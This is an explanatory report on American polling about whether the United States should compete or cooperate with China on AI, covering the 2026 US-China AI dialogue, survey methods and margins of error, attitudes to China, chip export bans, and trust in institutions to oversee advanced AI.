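# American and Chinese public opinion on cooperating with rival states on AI

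## What do polls on AI cooperation with a rival ask about?

Pollsters ask people in rival states, above all the United States and China, whether their government should compete with its rival on artificial intelligence (AI), cooperate, or do some of each. They offer these options because the two countries treat AI as a field of economic and military competition but also share some of its dangers. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) named among these dangers AI-assisted terrorist attacks and, at the extreme, human extinction. Most of these polls come from the United States, and most date from 2025 and 2026.

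### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that vary widely in how much they demand of governments. The least demanding are talks and an incident channel, which is a direct line for one government to warn the other that an AI system has caused serious harm or may be about to. These don't require either side to give up anything it planned to build. Common safety standards demand more, because both governments would have to make their companies run the same kinds of tests, or meet the same thresholds, before releasing a powerful model. Each would rely largely on the other's word that it was doing so.

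In a mutual slowdown, both countries would hold back the development of more powerful systems. A country that slows down alone risks falling behind. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported. A promise from Beijing to slow down as well would ease that worry only if Americans believed it. A verified treaty is meant to make such promises believable by adding ways to check that each side keeps to the written limits, such as inspecting data centres or counting the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

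Common standards, a mutual slowdown and a verified treaty are all forms of joint safety agreement, in which the United States and China both accept limits, tests or disclosure requirements for advanced AI. Pooled development is a more radical idea, in which rival states would build the most advanced AI together in a shared project or institution. Each would have to give the other access to technology it now guards.

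Support for one rung of this ladder is weak evidence of support for the next, because the sacrifices differ in kind as well as in size. A voter can favour an incident channel because they regard China as an enemy, but may refuse to slow American companies at all. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in the middle of the Cold War. Support also doesn't have to fall steadily at each higher rung, since the ladder ranks arrangements by what governments would have to do. Someone who rejects an unverified slowdown because it invites cheating could still accept a treaty with inspections. A headline that most Americans want to "work with China on AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement the pollster described and whether the question mentioned China or only "other countries".

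### Where diplomacy stands

In early December 2026 the two governments are at the lowest level of cooperation. They held a first AI dialogue just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During the visit they agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two results, although the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese side wrote "AI". The channel's purpose remains vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side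 would have to tell the other.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing advanced models, a plan described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could lead towards common standards, but neither government would have to use the tests it learned about.

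Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi differ in emphasis. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", meaning safety limits for both countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's wish to keep AI under human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. A further meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

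The more ambitious forms of cooperation seem a long way off. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Pollsters who ask about a slowdown, a treaty or pooled development are therefore asking people to judge an arrangement that has no text or inspectors, without knowing what their country would have to give up. People's answers then depend heavily on how the pollster describes the arrangement.

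### How pollsters put the question

The simplest polls ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that researches and polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about this one: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Institute reports that 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Answers like these show that few people object to an idea, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone would give up for it, because the statement mentions no drawback and some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given.

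Asking respondents to choose between two positions is more informative than asking whether they agree with one, because people easily say yes to a single statement. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters between May 15 and 18, 2026, whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Coordination got 51% and independence 49%. But these shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people had no view, and respondents could have taken "other countries" to mean Britain and Japan as readily as China. Someone who wants close coordination with allies against China and someone who wants a treaty with China could both have chosen coordination.

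A trade-off question presents an option together with a drawback. In a Politico poll of Americans published in September 2026, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Falling behind is a drawback of slowing down alone, and neither country would have to accept it if both kept to a mutual slowdown. A respondent who said no to the Politico question has therefore not rejected a joint safety agreement.

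Conjoint experiments are the most elaborate format. Respondents choose between two policy packages shown side by side, then repeat the task with several more pairs, while a computer randomly varies each package's features. For example, one draft AI agreement with China might allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres, last five years and include Europe, while another might have no inspections, last ten years and include only the two powers. Because the features are combined at random, the researcher can isolate the effect of each. If respondents choose drafts with inspections 56% of the time and drafts without them 44% of the time, inspections raise a draft's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over the other features. Respondents who dislike all agreements with China must still pick the less objectionable draft, so unless the researcher adds an option to refuse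 both, the experiment measures which terms people prefer but not whether they want an agreement.

### Who answers

Pollsters also differ in how they recruit respondents. For a probability panel, the polling organisation invites people chosen at random, commonly by drawing home addresses, then repeatedly surveys those who join, usually online. Everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited, and nobody can join without an invitation. The Pew Research Center (2026) used such a panel, the American Trends Panel, for a June 2026 survey on leadership in AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also used a probability-based online panel.

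An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically join through a website or an advertisement and answer surveys for small rewards. Such panels are cheap and fast, which is how the AI Policy Institute could interview its 1,007 voters in two days. To make the volunteers resemble the electorate, the Institute gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, based on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. These weights don't directly adjust for other traits. People who answer online surveys in their spare time may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and party, which could skew a poll about AI. The Institute points to a check from 2023, when it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is some reassurance, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, and two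 opt-in panels can share a bias.

Random samples are imperfect too, because many of the people selected decline to take part, and probability pollsters also weight their results. But they have a better starting point than pollsters who use opt-in panels, because the members of those panels selected themselves.

Some polls don't use a panel. Fox News, for example, drew its sample at random from a national voter file and reached people by landline, mobile phone and text message. Pew and Annenberg survey all adults, while Fox News surveys registered voters and the AI Policy Institute surveys likely voters, so small gaps between their results may only reflect these different populations.

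### What a margin of error means

Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error expresses how much. By convention it is wide enough that, if a pollster repeated the survey many times, the true figure would fall inside the margin about 95% of the time. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the formula is

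margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

Pollsters usually publish the margin of error for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. With 1,007 respondents, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

The AI Policy Institute, however, reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, which is wider than a simple random sample of that size would give. Weighting accounts for this sort of gap. If a poll of 100 people includes 75 who are over fifty and 25 who are younger, in a country where the two groups are equal in size, the pollster restores the balance by giving each older person a weight of 0.67 and each younger person a weight of 2. Half of the result then depends on 25 people, and each younger person's answer counts three times as much as an older person's. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights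 by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000 / 133, or 75, so the poll of 100 people is about as precise as a random sample of 75.

The formula can also be used to find the random sample size that a published margin implies. Setting the margin to 0.042 and solving for *n* gives 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)², or about 545, so the Institute's sample of 1,007 voters is about as precise as a random sample of 545. *AI Principles* (2026) gives a larger margin, ±4.7 points, for a web-panel survey of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, which corresponds to a random sample of about 435.

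Weighting makes probability panels less precise too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a result. Dividing its 1,320 adults by 1.67 gives an effective sample of about 790 and a margin of error of roughly ±3.5 percentage points.

Readers of AI polls often need to work out the margin of error for a lead or for one party's supporters. In a forced choice, every point one side gains is a point the other loses, so the margin on the lead is twice the margin on each share. For the 1,002 voters in the Fox poll, that means at least ±6 points, so a lead of 51 to 49 is a statistical tie. Margins are also larger for each party than for the whole sample. About a third of an American sample will be Republicans. In a poll like the Institute's, that is some 340 people, and if weighting reduces their precision as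 much as it reduces the whole sample's, their margin is about ±7 points. A five-point difference between Republicans and Democrats could easily be chance.

These calculations account only for random sampling error. For an opt-in panel, they also assume that weighting has made the volunteers representative. If it hasn't, interviewing ten times as many volunteers would shrink the margin of error without bringing the result closer to the truth.

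## How do Americans see China, and how much does leading in AI matter to them?

Most Americans describe China as a rival or an adversary, but most also want their government to cooperate with it. Pollsters measured both attitudes long before they asked about AI agreements. Their results suggest how much public goodwill an American negotiator could count on and where its limits are.

### The return to engagement

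The change is clearest in a question pollsters have repeated since 2006, which asks whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy research organisation, reports that 53% of Americans chose cooperation in July 2025 and 44% chose limiting China's power. Only 40% had chosen cooperation a year earlier, and it had last won a majority in 2019. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that support for cooperation rose further to 57% in July 2026, with 40% for limiting China's power.

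The polling firm Ipsos runs these surveys for the Council on a probability panel. The 2025 survey, partly funded by the Crown family and the Korea Foundation, covered 2,148 adults and had a margin of error of ±2.2 points. The margin for a change between two surveys is wider, here about √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. The 13-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the four-point rise that followed only slightly exceeds the margin, assuming the 2026 sample was of similar size.

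Other pollsters have also found that Americans' views of China are improving. In the Pew Research Center's annual survey, the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, as Yeung reported for CNN. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) adds that the share who call China an enemy fell significantly over the same years. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that argues for a less confrontational foreign policy, cites a 19-point rise in Gallup's favourability figure between 2023 and 2026.

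But these are rises from a very low base. Pew asked 1,168 adults in mid-September 2026 to rate China from 0 (as cold as possible) to 100 (as warm as possible), and Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of China have warmed in recent years*, describes feelings that are warmer than in 2021 but still mostly cold. On the Chicago Council's version of the scale, China's average was 39 in 2026, up from 26 in August 2024. (The Council's 2025 report gave the 2024 average as 24.)

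If 57% of Americans want friendly cooperation with China and only 27% have a favourable view of it, then at least about three in ten want to cooperate with a country they don't like. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different surveys, but it suggests that a president wouldn't have to make China popular before making a deal with it.

Most Americans see China as a rival or an adversary. In two surveys of about 1,000 adults each, from March and May 2026, Ipsos offered four descriptions of other countries. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 37% called China a rival to compete with and 21% an adversary in conflict with the United States. Only 18% called it a necessary partner and 2% an ally, while 21% didn't know. The hostile descriptions led the friendly ones by 38 points. A survey the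 same spring by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, found a 42-point lead, even though it used an opt-in panel and slightly different labels. The result is easier to believe because two such different samples agree.

### Two parties, and two kinds of Republican

The 2025 shift toward cooperation with China came from Democrats and independents. Support for cooperation rose 19 points in a year among Democrats, to 66%, and from 44% to 56% among independents. Only 33% of Republicans agreed, leaving the widest gap between the parties since the question was first asked.

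The Chicago Council on Global Affairs offers several explanations for the new support for cooperation with China. Democrats who accepted competition with China under President Joe Biden may not trust Trump to conduct it. Trump's tariffs raised prices and turned many people against a trade war. Democrats also now worry much more about corruption and threats to democracy at home than about anything China does. If the first explanation is right, some of the new support is opposition to Trump and could fade under a Democratic president who took a hard line with Beijing.

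Republicans have since begun to move toward cooperation too. Kafura reports that in July 2026, 57% of Republicans who don't identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement chose cooperation, while 63% of those who do chose to limit China's power. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans in the sample. If all of them who didn't choose limits chose cooperation, the share for the whole party would be 0.61 × 37 + 0.39 × 57, or about 45%. That is the maximum, but a share near it would be well above the 33% of 2025. Trump had met Xi in Beijing that May and was courting him, so the Republicans who moved were following their president's policy, while most MAGA supporters were not.

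One survey seems to show no party gap. In June 2025 the research organisation NORC interviewed more than 2,000 adults for the Committee of 100, a non-profit group of prominent Chinese Americans. Collitt, Jao and Tsai (2025), in *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach*, report that 59% wanted Washington to cooperate more closely with Beijing on "diplomatic issues" and on policies that matter to both. They call this genuine bipartisan agreement because 65% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favour.

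Only 33% of Republicans chose cooperation in the Chicago survey about a month later. Republican opinion can't have changed so much in a few weeks, so the gap between that figure and the 63% is probably due to wording. A Republican who wants Trump to press Xi over fentanyl or soybeans can endorse closer work on "diplomatic issues", and the statement doesn't include an alternative. In the Chicago survey, the same person could choose cooperation only by giving up the option of limiting China's power. The Committee's figure for independents, 39%, is even more surprising, since independents normally fall between the parties. NORC may have counted only people who lean towards neither party, a small group in which many have no opinion on foreign policy. The Committee's survey is still decent evidence that Americans don't object to diplomacy with China, but it does little to show that the parties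 agree about China.

The most recent survey again finds the parties divided. *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 25 to October 5, 2026 poll of 1,022 adults, commissioned by the Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution. The poll used Ipsos's probability panel and has a margin of error of ±3.1 points. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) summarises the results. Democrats strongly dislike the Chinese government but think the United States should cooperate with it where possible, and a majority called cooperation on shared challenges such as climate change and arms control a very important goal. Republicans want the United States to stay stronger than China and are uncomfortable with the prospect of China becoming its equal. People in both parties consider avoiding war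 with China very important.

Arms control is the item on that list most like a joint safety agreement on AI. Democratic voters who want arms control with China already accept the idea of two governments that distrust each other both taking on limits. Republican voters may accept it too, but would want to know whether the limits left America ahead.

### Wanting cooperation and expecting it

Support is also lower when people are asked whether cooperation is very important, evidently because many who favor it don't consider it a priority. In the summer of 2025, 59% of Americans wanted Washington to work more closely with Beijing on diplomatic issues, and 53% preferred friendly cooperation to limiting China. But when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about goals for the relationship, only 43% called working with China on issues of common concern very important. The parties were much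 further apart on this question, with 66% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans calling it very important.

Support for cooperation is lower when Americans are asked whether the two countries can cooperate than when they are asked whether Washington should. In 2023, most Americans told the Pew Research Center that the United States and China had little ability to cooperate. Respondents can answer a "should" question by stating a preference about their own government, but a "can" question requires a forecast that depends equally on Beijing, including whether Chinese leaders would want a deal and keep to it.

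Americans have a low opinion of Beijing's intentions. In the Chicago Council's spring 2026 surveys, 78% said China wants to play a dominant role in the world, and only 11% said it wants a shared leadership role. This is one of the few beliefs about China that the parties share, held by 89% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Someone can believe this and still favour cooperation if they think it is worth attempting but don't expect much to come of it.

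Timing also explains part of the difference. Pew asked its question in 2023, when favourable views of China stood at 14%, and a "should" question would have drawn little support then too. To separate the effects of wording and date, a pollster would have to ask a random half of a sample one version of the question and the rest the other.

Provisions for inspections might persuade voters who would like an AI agreement but expect China to cheat, but even good inspections won't persuade voters who think America's job is to hold China back. Polls that ask only whether the United States should cooperate don't measure how many supporters expect an agreement to fail, and opponents of a treaty would target those supporters.

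Americans may also favour cooperation as a way to beat China. More than a third of voters called China an outright enemy in a 2023 survey by the centre-left think tank Third Way. By 2025 that share had fallen by seven points. Third Way's *Americans want to outperform China not fight it* (2026) argues that voters had come to see that "you have to engage rivals in order to beat them". Third Way has a political message to promote, but its interpretation fits the other results better than the idea that Americans have simply become fond of China.

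### Where goodwill stops

Americans who want engagement also want to keep China from getting advanced technology. In the 2025 Chicago survey, 58% called maintaining the American edge in high technology a very important goal, second only to avoiding a military conflict (62%). Majorities of Democrats (57%), independents (52%) and Republicans (68%) agreed, and it was Republicans' top priority.

Support for export restrictions is higher still. In 2025, 68% of Americans would ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, as would 69% in spring 2026. If 68% favour a ban and 53% favour friendly cooperation, at least a fifth of Americans must want both. Democrats are the least supportive of the ban. Their support fell from 78% in 2024 to 56% in 2025 and was 61% in 2026, compared with 87% among Republicans. The shift in Democrats' views of China therefore extended to technology,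 but a majority of them still want the ban.

American Compass asked specifically about AI chips. YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters for it from May 1 to 5, 2026. The question began by telling respondents that the United States is far ahead of China in advanced AI chips, then gave arguments for selling them and for prohibiting sales. A follow-up question described a compromise, in which American companies would sell only chips a year or two behind the best, and again gave arguments on each side. American Compass combined the answers:

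| Group | Sell the most advanced chips | Sell only less advanced chips | Prohibit any sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Democrats | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| Independents | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Republicans | not shown | 29% | 67% |

The sponsor has a stake in this result, since it campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Respondents also had no "not sure" option, although few people can have had a settled view on which generation of chip to export. The 58% support for a total ban is therefore soft, and another pollster could probably shift much of it to the compromise. The finding that only 9% favored selling the best chips is more robust, because respondents had read a case for doing so and about nine in ten in every party still rejected it.

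American Compass asked the 909 people who wanted at least some restriction on China's access to chips which argument they found most compelling. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Only 17% chose the argument that America is in a race for AI leadership and should build the biggest possible lead. Another 18% chose the argument that China steals technology and then pushes American companies out, and 21% thought none of the arguments were good. For most supporters of a ban, then, winning the race isn't the main reason to keep chips from China.

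Many Americans also see no safe way to sell technology to Chinese firms. In the same survey, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can help the other. The other 30% thought America could do business with the companies while avoiding the military. Democrats favored the first view by 64% to 36%.

Even so, most voters do not want a general break with China. Asked about the coming summit in Beijing, 66% of those surveyed wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. American Compass classed 39% of its respondents as "China hawks" because they called China a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and at least some chip exports. Even these hawks preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%. Americans are also less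 wary of Chinese students and researchers than of Chinese products. In the Committee of 100's survey, only 23% supported a broad ban on Chinese students and researchers coming to the United States to do research.

These limits affect some forms of AI cooperation more than others. An incident channel or a common testing standard doesn't require an American company to sell anything to China. A joint safety agreement could also leave every export control in place, but Beijing might well ask for chips in return for signing. An American president would then have to defend the concession that voters most dislike. Pooled development would be even harder to defend, because Americans of both parties want to withhold the technology involved.

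### How much the AI lead matters

Americans are lukewarm about leading in AI, which is a separate question from whether they want to deny China the best chips. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

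Opinions differ most by age. Among adults aged 65 and over, 56% rate American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 51% of those aged 50 to 64, 37% of those aged 30 to 49, and 26% of those under 30. A larger share of the under-30s, 36%, say it matters little or not at all. Young Americans are also friendlier to China in general. *Poll shows US youth favor China engagement, reject restrictive policies* (Li, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports Chicago Council findings that most younger Americans don't regard China as a critical threat and prefer friendly cooperation. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that story, but American Compass, which has the opposite interest, found a similar pattern.

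Pew also asked which country is more advanced in developing AI. Three times as many people named China (36%) as the United States (12%), while 18% thought the two about equal and a third weren't sure. The American government sees it differently. When Bessent spoke of the Shenzhen meeting, he wanted American laboratories to *keep* their lead. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a global poll in which people in major allied countries increasingly saw China as the leader.

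When Pew's results are broken down by party and sex, the groups more likely to believe China is winning in AI tend to be less anxious for America to catch up.

| Group | US leadership extremely or very important | China is ahead | US is ahead | Not sure who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 36% | 12% | 33% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 30% | 17% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 43% | 9% | 32% |
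| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% | 29% |
| Women | 36% | 41% | 7% | 37% |

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead and less likely to think American leadership matters much. Women differ from men in the same way. These are group averages, and within each group the people who think China is ahead may still be the most eager to overtake it. But the averages show no sign of a general alarm like the one that followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957.

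The belief that China is ahead could raise or lower support for a treaty. Limits on both countries hold back the leader more, so an American who thinks China is ahead has some reason to welcome them. The same person might suspect that China would sign only if the terms let it keep its lead. With a third of adults unsure who leads, many would probably take their view from whichever politician they trust.

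When American Compass asked how important it was to win the AI race with China, 32% said very important, 18% somewhat important, and 10% not important, while 15% weren't sure. Another 25% chose the option "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress." (The report's summary says 54% thought winning was at least somewhat important, but the published figures add up to 50%, as the main text says.) In Pew's survey, a larger share, 77%, called American leadership at least somewhat important. Pew didn't offer an option that rejected the idea of a contest, and some respondents who called leadership "somewhat" important might have chosen that option.

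Views on this also differ by party and generation. 49% of Republicans said that winning the AI race was very important, compared with 21% of Democrats. 35% of Democrats said that AI is not a race, as did 35% of Gen Z voters (those born from 1997 onwards). Only 122 of the 1,000 respondents were Gen Z, so their figures have a margin of error of at least ±9 points, but Pew's much larger sample shows a generational difference in the same direction.

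### Control ranks above competition

Americans rank competing with China near the bottom when pollsters list it among other aims for AI policy. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel for a poll with the Associated Press from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers, compared with about half for promoting technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

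That last figure is close to Pew's 43%, although the questions differ, so somewhat under half of Americans probably care strongly about the AI contest. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control highly, while Republicans were more likely to rate competition highly. But respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them extremely important. The survey doesn't show which aim people who did so would prioritize if safety rules slowed American companies but not Chinese ones.

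Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of the poll's respondents thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and only 8% too slowly. The "too fast" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The majority among Republicans is important because Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. People under 30, who care least about American leadership, were more worried about the pace than people over 60.

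CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in mid-September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

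Those two fears can lead to opposite policies on China. Americans who fear an AI system that nobody controls have a reason to want Chinese companies under the same limits as American ones, since it matters little who built such a system. For those who fear a hostile government with powerful AI, the obvious response is to stop that government from getting it, which is the reason supporters of a total chip ban gave most often.

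## Would Americans support an AI safety agreement that includes China?

Many Americans would probably support one, but the evidence is indirect. Most poll questions about agreements name an ally, "other countries" or an unspecified international body as the partner. It is hard to find polls that name China and describe a specific measure, such as a channel for communicating about incidents, mutual limits or a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Estimates of support for a joint safety agreement therefore have to start from questions about similar arrangements.

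### Allies, other countries and China

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 55% of likely voters supported shared safety standards with "other countries". They had first read an argument for the standards, which was about allies, and an argument against them, that China would carry on without restrictions. As in the Fox News poll, some supporters may have wanted a bloc against China. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, found majority support for multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but also broad support for American advancement.

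If the AI Policy Institute's question had made China a party to the standards, support might have been lower, because most Americans distrust the Chinese government. It might also have been higher, because opponents would have lost their best argument, that China would be free to race ahead. The 55% figure doesn't show which effect would have been larger.

Support shrinks when a question mentions national control. *AI Governance* summarises a spring 2026 poll by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy. In the poll, 83% of Americans said they would slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, until its risks are better understood. But only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its AI. Support for coordination fell further when Fathom specified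 that it meant giving up some control over American decisions. Republicans were the only group to favour national control.

Reactions to foreigners don't fully explain the gap between 83% and 49%, because the first question mentioned no drawback, while the second asked people to give something up. Still, the further fall suggests that any treaty with China could lose support, since it would limit what Washington could decide alone.

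Support for international control seems much higher in an earlier survey. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 American registered voters and 118 AI experts from around the world on who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI. Respondents could choose the companies developing it, national governments, or a combination of international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. More than half of each group chose the international option. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose companies, so less than a quarter of voters chose national governments. The two groups disagreed more about pace, with voters keener to slow AI down.

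Neither sample is reliable enough to support firm conclusions. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 120 agreed to take part. The voters came from an online recruitment platform, and weighting them produced a design effect of 2.8, which reduced the effective sample to about 141. The margin of error is therefore roughly ±8 points, so the true share of voters choosing the international option could be below half. The option was also very broad, and the survey had no "none of these" answer, so a voter who trusted charities and universities but disliked treaties would have had to choose it.

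When pollsters name China in a question about AI, they usually ask what America should withhold from it. For example, 64% of likely voters in the same June 2026 poll that produced the 55% figure supported restricting exports of AI technology to "China, Russia, and other adversary nations", and 16% were opposed. But mentioning China doesn't always provoke hostility. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, between May 18 and 22, whether the United States should seek a closer or more distant relationship with China. Of these, 35% said closer, 15% more distant and 22% no change, while 29% weren't sure. Republicans (35%) were about as likely as Democrats (34%) to say closer, in the month that Trump met Xi in Beijing.

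### Whom Americans trust to run advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the most detailed study of which institutions Americans would trust. In March and April 2025, it surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel, and it paid for the survey with its own income and philanthropic gifts. RAND weighted the results to match census figures on age, sex, race, education, household size and income. It didn't weight by party, which could affect the results on subjects where Republicans and Democrats differ.

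RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports answers to two questions about competition. Respondents rated how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use" on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. 37% chose 10, 72% chose 6 or higher, and about 15% chose a number below 5. When asked how concerned they would be if China were the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher.

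Although the totals match, the answers only partly overlap. Their correlation was 0.56, so one rating accounts for about 31% (0.56²) of the variation in the other. People who knew more about AI also cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from general rivalry with China rather than from anything specific to AI. If so, better relations with China might help an AI agreement more than informing the public about AI would.

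The survey then turned to oversight, as Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report. Asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems at or above human level, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or higher. A further question asked about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents picked one answer from a list in random order:

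- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Of the people who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

These results imply that more than a fifth of Americans rejected every option on the list by choosing "none of the above". Call their share *n*. Each of the two multinational partnerships was less popular than "none of the above", so together they had less than 2*n*. They also had more than half of the remaining responses, or more than (1 − *n*)/2. So 2*n* must be greater than (1 − *n*)/2, which means *n* is above 20%.

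Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every institution they were offered. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 44% had at least some (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Balara also described little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI (*Voters say go slow on AI development*, December 2025).

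Others may have chosen "none of the above" because RAND didn't offer the option they wanted. In Fathom's poll, 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Respondents who wanted independent experts in charge might welcome an agreement supervised by scientists, but those who distrust all large institutions would probably distrust an international inspectorate too.

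### Can Americans want to win and still accept shared oversight?

Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see AI as a contest between nations but also trust multinational bodies to oversee it. Both attitudes are common in the sample. But the conclusion relies on combining public-private partnerships with multinational ones, and a public-private partnership can be entirely American, with the federal government and a few companies running AI systems together. The wording for the multinational partnership didn't mention China either, and some respondents may have thought of multinational corporations.

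RAND's question was also about who should "manage and operate" AI. A joint safety agreement would normally leave American companies running their own systems under limits that China also accepted. A respondent could support such an agreement and still choose private firms or the US government.

The regression shows more about how the attitudes fit together. The researchers used a multinomial logit model, which compares each option with a baseline, here "none of the above":

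ln(*P*(option) / *P*(none)) = *a* + *b*₁ × monitoring + *b*₂ × US leadership + *b*₃ × concern about China + terms for generation, income and sex.

Each option has its own set of coefficients. For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on monitoring is 0.208. Since e^0.208 is 1.23, each extra point a person gives to the importance of monitoring is associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", if their other answers and characteristics are the same. The table converts the main coefficients in this way and uses "n.s." to mark those that could easily be due to chance.

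| Option, compared with "none of the above" | Per point: monitoring matters | Per point: US leadership matters | Per point: concern about China leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | −4% (n.s.) |
| Public-private partnership | +2% (n.s.) | +28% | +4% (n.s.) |
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |
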